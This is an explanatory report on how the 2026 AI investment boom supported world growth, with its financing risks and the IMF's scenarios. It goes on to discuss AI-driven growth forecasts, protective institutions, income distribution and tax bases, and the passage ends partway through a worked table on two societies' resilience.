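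## The AI investment boom and the world economy in 2026

Spending on AI helped the world economy through an energy crisis in 2026, a shock that AI had not caused. The war in the Middle East kept oil above $100 a barrel, yet in October the IMF raised its forecast for world growth that year from 3.0% to 3.1%. It did so largely because of strong investment in AI infrastructure, as Lawder reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

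AI investment only partly cushioned the world economy from the oil shock, since growth was still below the 3.5% recorded in 2025. Some of the cushioning also came from oil producers and buyers, who had adapted to the shock.

Most of this growth came from building AI rather than using it. Georgieva describes the boom as a boost to demand, with the larger productivity gains still to come. The difference matters for resilience because a chip factory loses orders when investment slows, while a firm that has learned to produce more with the same staff keeps that advantage.

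The formula for national output explains how a data centre in one country can raise output in another:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company builds a data centre for $1 billion, including $600 million of imported equipment. US investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $600 million, so US output rises by only $400 million. The other $600 million counts as exports from the countries that made the equipment. This helps explain why the IMF raised its forecasts especially for suppliers of AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

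These exporters depend on very few customers. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

### Growth in fewer countries

Xinhua reports that by October, 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, and the IMF had lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies. A country's contribution to world growth is its share of world output multiplied by its growth rate, so one that produces 0.1% of world output and grows by 5% adds only 0.005 percentage points. Large economies therefore always account for most of world growth, and a count of 32 is not alarming by itself. The drop from 54 is more significant. The relative sizes of economies hardly change in six months, so the drop mainly reflects changes in growth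 rates.

The figure does not measure dependence on AI. Part of the drop is due to the war. The IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3%, and a shrinking economy adds nothing to world growth. India, with expected growth of 7%, would probably be among the 32 even without an AI boom.

The strongest economies had close ties to the AI hardware industry and little exposure to the energy shock. Energy importers with few ties to that industry, including many low-income countries, faced higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes.

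The boom thus supported the world average without protecting the countries that the energy shock hurt most, because income from South Korea's chip exports, for example, does not pay for another country's fuel. The boom may also have made borrowing harder for some of those countries. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) projected that AI investment would push up interest rates. It warned that higher rates could leave some governments with less room to spend, while faster growth gave others, such as the United States, more.

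Countries that gained from the boom could also suffer together. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that AI-related goods account for up to 80% of recent growth in world exports, according to *IMF总裁警告：AI这条腿一旦打晃，全球金融都要遭殃* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A sharp fall in AI spending would weaken several of the healthiest economies at once, while many energy importers were still recovering. This resembles the example of the ten regions that depend on the same thing.

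### Borrowing to build data centres

Goldman Sachs projected in August that worldwide capital spending on AI would exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. The five biggest are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

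Hyperscalers now borrow heavily to pay for this. Their share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. At a European Central Bank (ECB) forum in the summer, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, gave a much higher figure for AI-related debt, nearly half of the investment-grade bonds issued that year. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reported his remarks in *AI究竟是福是祸？* (2026).

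The two estimates can both be right, because Georgieva's 10% covers only hyperscalers. "AI-related" is broader and could include chip makers, data-centre builders and the power companies that supply data centres. It could also include companies that would have borrowed anyway, so half is probably too high an estimate of what the AI boom added to borrowing.

Besides issuing bonds, a hyperscaler can rent a data centre from a separate company that borrowed the money to build it. The loan then doesn't appear among the hyperscaler's own debts. Such off-balance-sheet commitments by the five largest hyperscalers exceeded the debt on their balance sheets at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), which cites the rating agency Moody's.

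Debt makes poor results more dangerous. A company that raised its money by selling shares can keep operating when results are poor, although its shares lose value, but a company that borrowed still has to pay its lenders and fails if it can't. Tobias Adrian, head of the IMF's capital markets department, worries most that AI companies and their investors are both borrowing.

Losses multiply when both a company and its investors borrow. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, half of them bought with borrowed money, so its shares are worth $50 million. An investor buys all the shares with $25 million of their own money and $25 million in loans. If the assets lose 20% of their value, the shares fall by 40%, to $30 million. The investor still owes $25 million, so they have only $5 million left, a loss of 80%.

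### Suppliers that finance their customers

Part of the boom depends on circular financing, in which suppliers finance customers' purchases of their products. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invests in companies that buy its chips. Hyperscalers invest in AI developers, which then rent computing power from them. The IMF puts such arrangements at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). This total should not be added to Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion figure for yearly spending, because suppliers' money helps pay for some of the same equipment. The two-thirds is also not comparable with the 10% and the half, which measure how much of the bond market AI companies use.

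A hypothetical example shows who bears the loss when such an arrangement fails. A chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, outside lenders add $20 billion, and the developer spends all $30 billion on chips. The developer then goes bankrupt and its chips sell for $12 billion. The lenders have first claim on this money, so they recover $12 billion and lose $8 billion, while the chip maker loses its whole $10 billion. If the chip maker had provided all $30 billion itself, it would have borne the entire $18 billion loss.

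The chip maker also loses a customer when other customers are probably cutting their orders. Its earlier sales may then look less impressive, because its own investment helped to pay for them. Such financing makes it hard for investors to know how much users want AI. UBS analyst Tim Arcuri has calculated that Nvidia could remove more than $50 billion from the system if it became more cautious about financing other companies, 凤凰网 reports.

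### How a fall in expected profits would spread

Georgieva says that disappointing revenue, a serious incident with an advanced AI model, or a cyberattack could make investors expect lower profits from AI. A failure or misuse of AI could therefore set off an economic shock far larger than its direct damage.

Competition could also make profits disappoint. In its April outlook, the IMF warned that rivalry between AI companies could force prices down even if AI made the economy more productive. Investors would lose money, but part of their loss would be a gain for customers, who would pay less for useful AI. Higher productivity would also make the country richer and better able to help anyone hurt by the crash in share prices. If AI failed to raise productivity, share prices would fall just as far, but the country would lack the growth that was supposed to pay for recovery.

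Share prices would probably fall first, and the losses would reach people who never chose to bet on AI. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, make up about 40% of its value, and most of them owe much of their rise to AI. If these ten lost half their value and the rest lost nothing, the index would fall by about 20%, and someone with $100,000 in a fund that follows it would lose about $20,000.

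Households that feel poorer spend less. Suppose, for illustration, that households own $50 trillion of shares and cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar they lose. A 20% fall in share prices would cost them $10 trillion and reduce their spending by $300 billion a year, or 1% of output in a $30 trillion economy. Rich households own most shares and can often absorb a loss without spending much less, but people who own no shares could still lose their jobs when sales fall.

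Companies would cut investment too. AI developers would find it harder to raise money and would order fewer chips and data centres. Builders and equipment makers would lose work, and some half-finished projects would be worth little. The IMF's January update lists the rapid obsolescence of unused equipment among the costs, along with moving workers and capital to other uses.

### Losses for lenders and pension funds

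An AI downturn might hurt banks less than pension funds. In May, the ECB modelled what would happen if AI revenue disappointed and the losses spread through private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or bond markets). According to Shaping Tomorrow, pension funds would lose 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers about 4%, while banks would lose at most 1.3% of their equity, the part of their assets that belongs to shareholders.

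These percentages understate the gap. If a bank's equity is 8% of its assets, a loss of 1.3% of equity is about 0.1% of assets. The ECB scenario therefore looks quite different from a banking crisis, in which people cannot withdraw their deposits and firms cannot borrow. But future pensioners would still be poorer, and weakened insurers would be less able to absorb another shock.

Banks' exposure to the boom goes beyond losses on private credit. They lend to companies that build AI infrastructure, and their own use of AI exposes them to new security threats (Reuters, *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount*, 2026). One large cyberattack could harm a bank's operations and its AI loans at the same time.

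An investor can also hold several kinds of asset that depend on AI without realizing it. A pension fund that owns technology shares, a stake in an infrastructure fund, private loans and property debt might consider itself well diversified, but all four may depend on companies continuing to rent data centres. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a stress test designed to find such shared exposures. It suggests that the five hyperscalers can manage their own debts and that this is not a repeat of the 2008–2009 financial crisis, but that looking only at the hyperscalers misses a large part of the risk.

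Some buffers are also hard to use when people need them. By April, several large managers of private credit funds, including Blackstone and KKR, had limited how much money investors could withdraw, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans at low prices in a panic, but investors who counted on the money have to find it elsewhere, perhaps by selling other assets.

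### Damage in other countries

In a downturn, exporters of AI hardware such as South Korea and Malaysia would lose orders as soon as American companies stopped expanding their data centres. Countries that sell no AI equipment would also be hit, because frightened lenders charge more for loans of every kind. Foreign investors also own large amounts of AI companies' shares and bonds, and Georgieva warns that in a severe case "the losses could spread around the world".

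A country that gained little from the boom can therefore still bear part of the loss. The government of an oil importer with no AI industry, for example, would pay higher interest if lenders became nervous. Its people would have good reason to feel that others had taken the risk on their behalf.

The energy shock could also reduce the AI investment that cushions the economy against it. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the war interrupted a rise in share prices to which the hyperscalers' spending had contributed. The IMF warned at the time that a long war could significantly slow AI investment. By October that had not happened, and the investment was still cushioning the economy.

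### The IMF's scenarios

The IMF has estimated how much a correction in AI shares would cost the world economy, and how much the economy would gain from faster AI adoption. The figures for the first and third scenarios come from the IMF's January update, and those for the second come from the IMF's October outlook, as reported by 凤凰网.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Effect compared with the IMF's central forecast |
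|---|---|---|
| Moderate correction | AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder in general | World growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 |
| AI disappoints investors | US shares fall by 20% in 2026 | World output 1.1% lower by 2028 |
| Rapid adoption | AI spreads quickly and raises productivity | World growth up to 0.3 points higher in 2026 |

The first scenario, from October 2025, also assumes that credit tightens more widely, so only part of the economic loss comes from AI. The IMF calls the effect on growth highly uncertain and says it depends on how financial markets react.

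The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a loss of 0.3 points after producers and buyers had adjusted. A moderate AI correction, with a loss of 0.4 points, would have roughly doubled the damage if it had come in the same year.

In the second scenario, the 1.1% loss is to the level of output by 2028, not to growth in a single year. The world economy takes about four months to grow by that much at the 3.4% rate the IMF expects for 2027, so the world would still be richer in 2028 than it is now. But a small average loss can include deep recessions in a few countries, and the people who lose their jobs are not the ones who profited most from the boom.

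If the moderate correction and rapid adoption were equally likely in January, their average effect on world growth would have been almost zero, but the two outcomes were 0.7 percentage points apart, more than a fifth of total growth. An economy that relies heavily on AI investment can have the same average growth as a more varied one and still be much harder to plan for.

None of these scenarios covers the case in which AI succeeds but still harms people. Slok also sees a danger that successful AI could replace so many workers that consumer spending falls and causes a recession. Profits could hold up for a while in such an economy, so a rising stock market would be little reassurance.

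### Warnings in November

Investors became nervous soon after the October outlook. On 16 November, Georgieva said the world economy was "standing on one leg", and that leg was AI, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. She feared that investors might suddenly lose confidence and withdraw their money. By 19 November, the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down more than 4% for the month and heading for its worst November since 2008, according to 凤凰网's *纳指暴跌后IMF再补刀* (2026).

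Georgieva called the recent price swings orderly and expected "perhaps a little bit more" of a correction, which would bring prices to a more sustainable level, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026). She was more worried about the growth of circular financing and its shift from shares to debt than about its current size. A small correction could improve resilience if it led companies to borrow less before their debts grew much larger.

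International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. Concern tends to rise after prices fall, so the survey is weak evidence that the danger itself grew that much.

Economists can expect great things from AI and still think investors have paid too much. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble" but expected AI to raise productivity substantially. Krugman admitted he was surprisingly uncertain.

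### Disagreement among finance experts

In October, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether investment in AI puts the wider economy at risk. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed, because hyperscalers dominate share indices, have taken on more debt and buy from suppliers that fund them. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth also agreed, but considered the risk well worth taking because the expected benefits are high.

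John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He accepted that investors were making a big bet, but argued that the largest dangers hit many industries at once, as wars and financial crises do. In 2026 the war did more harm to the world economy than any fall in AI shares, which supports his argument. But Acemoglu and colleagues showed that trouble in one industry can affect a whole economy if enough other industries depend on it. AI is now a large part of share indices, bond markets and world trade, so trouble in AI might spread to other industries.

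The panel also considered whether the flow of money between AI companies adds to the danger. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought it does, because the links between providers and users of money make the system more fragile, though not necessarily less efficient. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagreed, arguing that when chip makers lend to their customers, more of the risk stays inside the AI sector, leaving banks and pension funds with less to lose.

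The example of the bankrupt developer partly supports Parker, since the chip maker provided all the money and outside lenders lost nothing. His argument is weaker where outsiders supply much of the debt, as they do when they buy hyperscalers' bonds. Pension funds also own the chip makers' shares, so they lose some money either way. But a fall in those shares does not force a pension fund into default, whereas an unpaid loan can bankrupt a lender that has itself borrowed heavily. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know who ultimately holds the two-thirds of circular financing that is debt.

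### Comparison with the dot-com bust

Investors made a similar bet on the internet in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq Composite index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was short and mild, and the internet went on to surpass most expectations. This is some reason to think that an economy can survive a crash in technology shares and keep the technology. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel financed their customers then, as Nvidia does now. Campbell Harvey of Duke University, who was uncertain about the panel's second question, thinks the crucial difference is that Nvidia's financing is small compared with its cash flows and its finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. Other differences are less reassuring. By October 2025 the S&P 500 was already more concentrated than in the dot-com years, according to The Irish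 Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas fibre-optic cables from the 1990s stayed useful for decades.

### Less room to respond

Central banks usually respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, but high inflation makes this harder. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026. It does not expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% in the United States and the euro area until mid-2028. A deep recession would reduce inflation and give central banks more freedom to cut rates, though probably only after people had begun to lose their jobs.

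Many governments also have less money to spare. *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that energy prices, concentrated AI investment and the cost of debt have left countries less able to absorb another shock. The January update projected that the world's public debt would exceed 100% of GDP by the end of the decade. A government that uses the extra revenue from a boom to reduce its debt is better prepared for a bust than one that treats the revenue as permanent and then has to cut spending or borrow more when people need help.

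Georgieva recommends strengthening defences before any crash, including rules on how much capital banks must hold and how much they may lend to one group of borrowers. These rules can work even if nobody knows when AI shares will fall. But they would do little about the larger losses in the ECB scenario, which pension funds and insurers bear.

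## Scenarios of fast AI-driven growth

The economic gains from using AI were still small in mid-2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found little effect on American productivity or jobs, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. If the gains grow, societies will have more money to protect themselves. How much that helps depends on who receives the money and whether societies have time to turn it into working safeguards.

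### Forecasts of modest growth

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual US productivity growth range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). They differ largely because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will improve and by how much. Suppose AI makes 5% of all work 15% more productive, the average gain one study found among customer-support agents in the Philippines. Output then rises by 0.75% over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. If AI instead makes 15% of all work 50% more productive, output rises by 7.5% over a decade, or about 0.7 points a year. Both pairs of assumptions are within the range of published findings.

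The World Bank used such estimates to build three scenarios for 2026 to 2039. Without AI, it expects world productivity to grow by 0.8% a year. AI adds 0.6 points to this in the most cautious scenario and 1 point in the middle one. In the most optimistic scenario, it adds 1.9 points, bringing productivity growth to 2.7% a year and matching the strongest decade on record. The world economy's potential growth, the fastest it can sustain without inflation, is heading for about 2.2% a year this decade, down from 3.6% in the 2000s. Adding AI's contribution to that 2.2% gives growth of about 2.8%, 3.2% and 4.1% in the three scenarios.

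These are upper bounds, because they assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and only a quarter of their people used the internet in 2022. The countries where disasters kill the largest share of people may therefore gain the least income from AI.

Most forecasters also expect modest growth. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the public. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median forecast in every expert group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official baselines of about 2%. Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that about 80% of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like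 that of 2026.

Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave an average probability of 14% to a world in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that world, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, while AI experts expected 5.3%. An economy growing at 3.5% would still be 25% larger in 2050 than one growing at 2.5%.

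### Tasks that hold back growth

Economists can expect astonishing AI but ordinary growth because the tasks that AI cannot do may limit how much the economy produces. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

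The size of the effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. If σ is below 1, then

output after ÷ output before = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that AI makes unlimited | Output if σ = 0.2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
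|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times as much | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times |

Jones published the essay in the summer 2026 issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Taylor, 2026), by the journal's managing editor, reports its calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. The formula gives the same figure if σ is 0.2, but output would double if σ were 0.5. The formula assumes that displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks, and output would rise more if they did.

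Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built weak links into a model of the whole economy and simulated two scenarios. If automation continues as it has since 1950, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates without limit, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. Both results are preliminary and depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year.

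### The case for explosive growth

Some people expect AI to remove the weak links much sooner. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* explains the argument for growth of 20% to 30% a year. AI would do any work a person can, from technical research to making coffee, better and more cheaply. It might also automate the search for new ideas, which would speed up growth further.

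A blogger known as Bayesian Investor, who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, predicted that the American economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times as large. The blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will do general physical work as well as people. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower forecast implies the 2040s or later.

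In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey makes the related criticism that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago. This is a fair objection to the slower forecast, which is based on past automation. It is a weaker objection to the general argument about weak links, because even a perfect AI model needs robots, electricity and land to produce most goods.

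*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describes three scenarios in which output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. The differences depend on how much work AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it improves each task. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. The researchers assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and their model leaves out catastrophes and financial crises.

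| Forecast | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slower simulation | US, 2.5% a year by 2075 | Automation continues at its past pace |
| Economists in the survey | US, 3.5% a year by 2050 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| World Bank, most optimistic scenario | World, about 4% a year | AI spreads widely and repeats the best decade for productivity |
| AI experts in the survey | US, 5.3% a year by 2050 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
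| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US, 15% a year by 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| Bayesian Investor | US, 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 | Robots soon match people at general physical work |

### AI research and the pace of institutions

Many forecasts of explosive growth also assume that AI will soon do most AI research, so that each generation of models builds a better one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended research. AI has improved rapidly at the easily checked tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a test. In their group's first tests of open-ended research, however, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This result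 may not last long as models improve, and the group plans to repeat the tests.

Faster research would not necessarily bring faster growth. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, AI's effect on the discovery of new ideas raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030, because research still needs physical work such as running experiments. They think this estimate is probably too low, since the model omits some of the ways better research speeds up automation.

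Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the finance economist Anil Kashyap made a similar point about a Citrini Research scenario in which AI agents raise output while office workers lose their jobs and spending power. He argued that the scenario assumed large organizations would react far faster than they plausibly could. The layoffs in the scenario began in early 2026, but Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis that June, found small and mixed effects on jobs.

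The danger from AI may increase quickly even if institutions are slow. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because damage to one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. AI has to improve thousands of kinds of work to raise national income by much, but a criminal may need only a model that is very good at breaking into a bank's software to cause a disaster. A society could therefore face the danger years before it has the extra income.

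### Growth that outruns protection

Suppose a country needs 15 years to build an institution that protects people against AI-caused shocks, such as an inspectorate for the AI systems in hospitals and power grids. It has to pass laws, train inspectors, resolve court cases and earn the trust of the organizations it inspects. Meanwhile, exposure grows at the same rate as income, *g*:

years for income to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

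exposure after 15 years = exposure today × (1 + *g*)¹⁵

| Growth per year | Years for income to double | Exposure after 15 years | Share that an inspectorate of today's size could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times today's | 74% |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 times | 48% |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 times | 24% |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2% |

At 30% growth, income in this example has also risen 51-fold, so the country could afford an inspectorate 51 times as large. But it might have no experienced inspectors to hire and no tested rules for them to apply, which would be a bigger obstacle than money. The shortage would be like that of masks in early 2020.

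AI could also shorten the 15 years needed to build the inspectorate. To keep exposure from growing more than it does in 15 years of 2% growth, the country would have to finish the inspectorate in about six years at 5% growth, three years at 10%, and 14 months at 30%. AI would therefore have to speed up institution-building about as much as it speeds up economic growth.

Weak links, the steps that AI doesn't speed up, make that difficult. Suppose research, drafting and software take up 5 of the 15 years, and elections, court cases and practical training take up the other 10. If AI makes the first group ten times as fast, the total falls only to 10.5 years. At 30% annual growth, exposure by then is 16 times its starting level instead of 51 times, which is still far more than the country planned for.

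Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether the remaining ten years could be shortened. When clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether better methods, such as tests on computer models of the body, could make the trials faster. Societies can also act quickly in an emergency, as they did with relief payments and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. But both relied on existing tax offices, laboratories and drug regulators. To act quickly during an AI-caused shock, a country would have to build their equivalents beforehand.

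The assumption that exposure grows only as fast as income could be too optimistic. Suppose that over 15 years income grows by 2% a year and the share of the economy that relies on AI rises from 10% to 60%. Exposure would then be about eight times its starting level, the same as if the economy had grown by 15% a year with the share unchanged. A serious timing problem can therefore arise without explosive growth, and it may have begun already. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

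A country can also gain time by limiting exposure. For example, grid operators could give AI control of one region at a time. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they warn against protecting existing practices for their own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI and want it to become central.

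### Income that moves from workers to owners

How well growth can protect a society also depends on who receives the new income. Part of it goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as companies, machines, land and data centres. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of income falls from 60% today to 45% in 2030. Because output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, workers as a group earn about the same as they would have without AI, while owners of capital earn about 80% more.

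The effects in this scenario also differ widely among workers. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher. Almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Workers might recover their share later. In standard economic models, high profits lead companies to build more machines, competition then lowers the return on capital, and the gains from higher productivity eventually go to wages. But this assumes that people still have tasks to do. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh found that wages can rise indefinitely if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines can do every task, as Dorrell recounts. Wages could collapse even before then if automation advances faster than companies build new machines and workplaces for people to use.

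Households that depend on wages would then have less to save before a shock and less to live on after it. A study of British households by Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli at the IMF found that workers with the highest incomes also had the most wealth and depended least on wages. They could cope better with losing a job to AI, and they would gain most from higher returns on capital. AI was also more likely to assist them in their jobs than to replace them, so they would be less likely to need to draw on their wealth.

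The richest tenth of US households own 71% of the country's wealth, and the surveyed economists expected this share to rise to 80% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Even with their share falling from 29% to 20%, the other nine-tenths would be about 60% richer on average in 2050 than in 2025 if total wealth grew by 3.5% a year. But this average would include many households that own almost nothing.

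Lower wages can also weaken the economy's ability to recover. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas supposes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If income moves from workers to owners, total spending can fall even though companies could produce more. In an extreme example, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 5% and output falls by almost half. The example assumes that owners do not invest what they save and that people run out of new things to want. Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall, partly because governments would step in, but thinks weak demand could slow growth.

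### A tax system built on wages

Most rich countries would have to support people who lose their jobs with money raised partly from taxes on employment. According to Dorrell, these taxes provide just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in the United Kingdom. The economist Daron Acemoglu has calculated that American taxes add about 25% to the cost of labour but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment.

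Applying those two rates to all income from work and capital gives a rough idea of how revenue might change in the extreme scenario.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 132 |
| Income from work | 60 | 59 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 73 |
| Tax on work at 25% | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Tax on capital at 5% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Total revenue | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 17% | 14% |

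Output is 32% higher, but revenue is only 9% higher, while far more people need unemployment benefits. To keep revenue at 17% of output, the government would have to raise the tax rate on capital from 5% to about 10.5%. Real governments also tax consumption, property and profits, so their revenue would probably fall less as a share of output than in this example.

Higher taxes on capital also have drawbacks. The IMF researchers simulated a 15% tax on capital income in the United Kingdom. The tax limited inequality and left many households better off, but because people invested less, total household income fell by more than twice the revenue raised. Companies can also move profits and data centres abroad, which makes it hard for one country to raise such taxes alone.

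Explosive growth would make it easier to raise tax revenue. If output rose tenfold and all of it went to owners of capital, a 5% tax on their income would still bring in almost three times as much as the whole tax system did before. The danger to public finances is therefore greatest if AI replaces many workers without raising output much.

A government that relies on taxing AI profits can have less money for relief when people need it. Suppose these taxes provide 30% of its revenue, and a serious AI failure halves the companies' profits for a year. Revenue would fall by 15% just as the government had to pay for relief. Revenue from wage taxes also falls in recessions, but it comes from many industries, not all of which would fail together.

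### The resource curse

Oil-rich countries show what can go wrong when wealth needs few workers. Many have grown more slowly, or have less accountable governments, than their income would suggest, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with income from a few oil fields does not need to tax most of its people. It can neglect the tax offices and public services that other governments need, and it has less reason to listen to voters. Oil exports can also raise the value of the currency, which makes other industries less competitive abroad and leaves the country more dependent on oil.

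AI could have a similar effect if a few companies produced much of a country's income and paid most of its taxes. Dorrell warns that the government might then respond more to those companies than to its citizens. If tax offices and public services declined as a result, the country could lose some of the state capacity that helps protect people in disasters. Trust could also fall, as trust in political institutions did in Portugal, Greece and Spain when unemployment rose in the early 2010s. The Covid-19 evidence suggests that trust helps a country limit a pandemic.

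The resource curse has important exceptions. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is still one of the best-governed countries in the world. Botswana grew quickly for decades after it began to mine diamonds. Economists also disagree about how much of the pattern is caused by resources, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed.

Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable tax administration when it found oil. It taxed oil profits heavily, saved much of the revenue in a public fund that invests abroad, and limited how much of the fund the government could normally spend each year. Because the fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, a fall in oil prices does not destroy the savings Norway needs when its oil revenue drops.

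Norway also had plenty of time. It created the fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996, 27 years after the discovery. An economy growing 10% a year would become 13 times as large in that time.

Income from AI could be harder to manage than income from oil because an AI company, unlike an oil field, can move much of its business to a country with lower taxes. It could also be easier to manage, because a country that uses AI widely can make many industries more productive and need not depend on a single export. The greater difficulty for most countries is that they have no large AI companies to tax. They could lose jobs to foreign AI while the profits go to shareholders and governments elsewhere.

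### Two societies with the same average income

Two societies with the same average income can cope very differently with the same shock. For example, two societies might each have 100 households with an average income of $100,000. Every household earns $60,000 from work, and capital income averages another $40,000 per household.

In the society with concentrated ownership, half the households own no capital, and the other half each receive $80,000 in capital income. In the society with a public fund, the fund owns half of all capital and pays every household a dividend of $20,000. Half the households own the rest of the capital and each receive another $40,000 from it.

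AI then replaces the workers in 20 households, ten from each half, and they find no other work for a year. Each society loses $1.2 million, or 12% of its income.

| | Concentrated ownership | Public fund |
|---|---|---|
| Income without private capital, before job loss | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Income without private capital, after job loss | $0 | $20,000 |
| Income with private capital, before job loss | $140,000 | $120,000 |
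| Income with private capital, after job loss | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of raising every household to $50,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |

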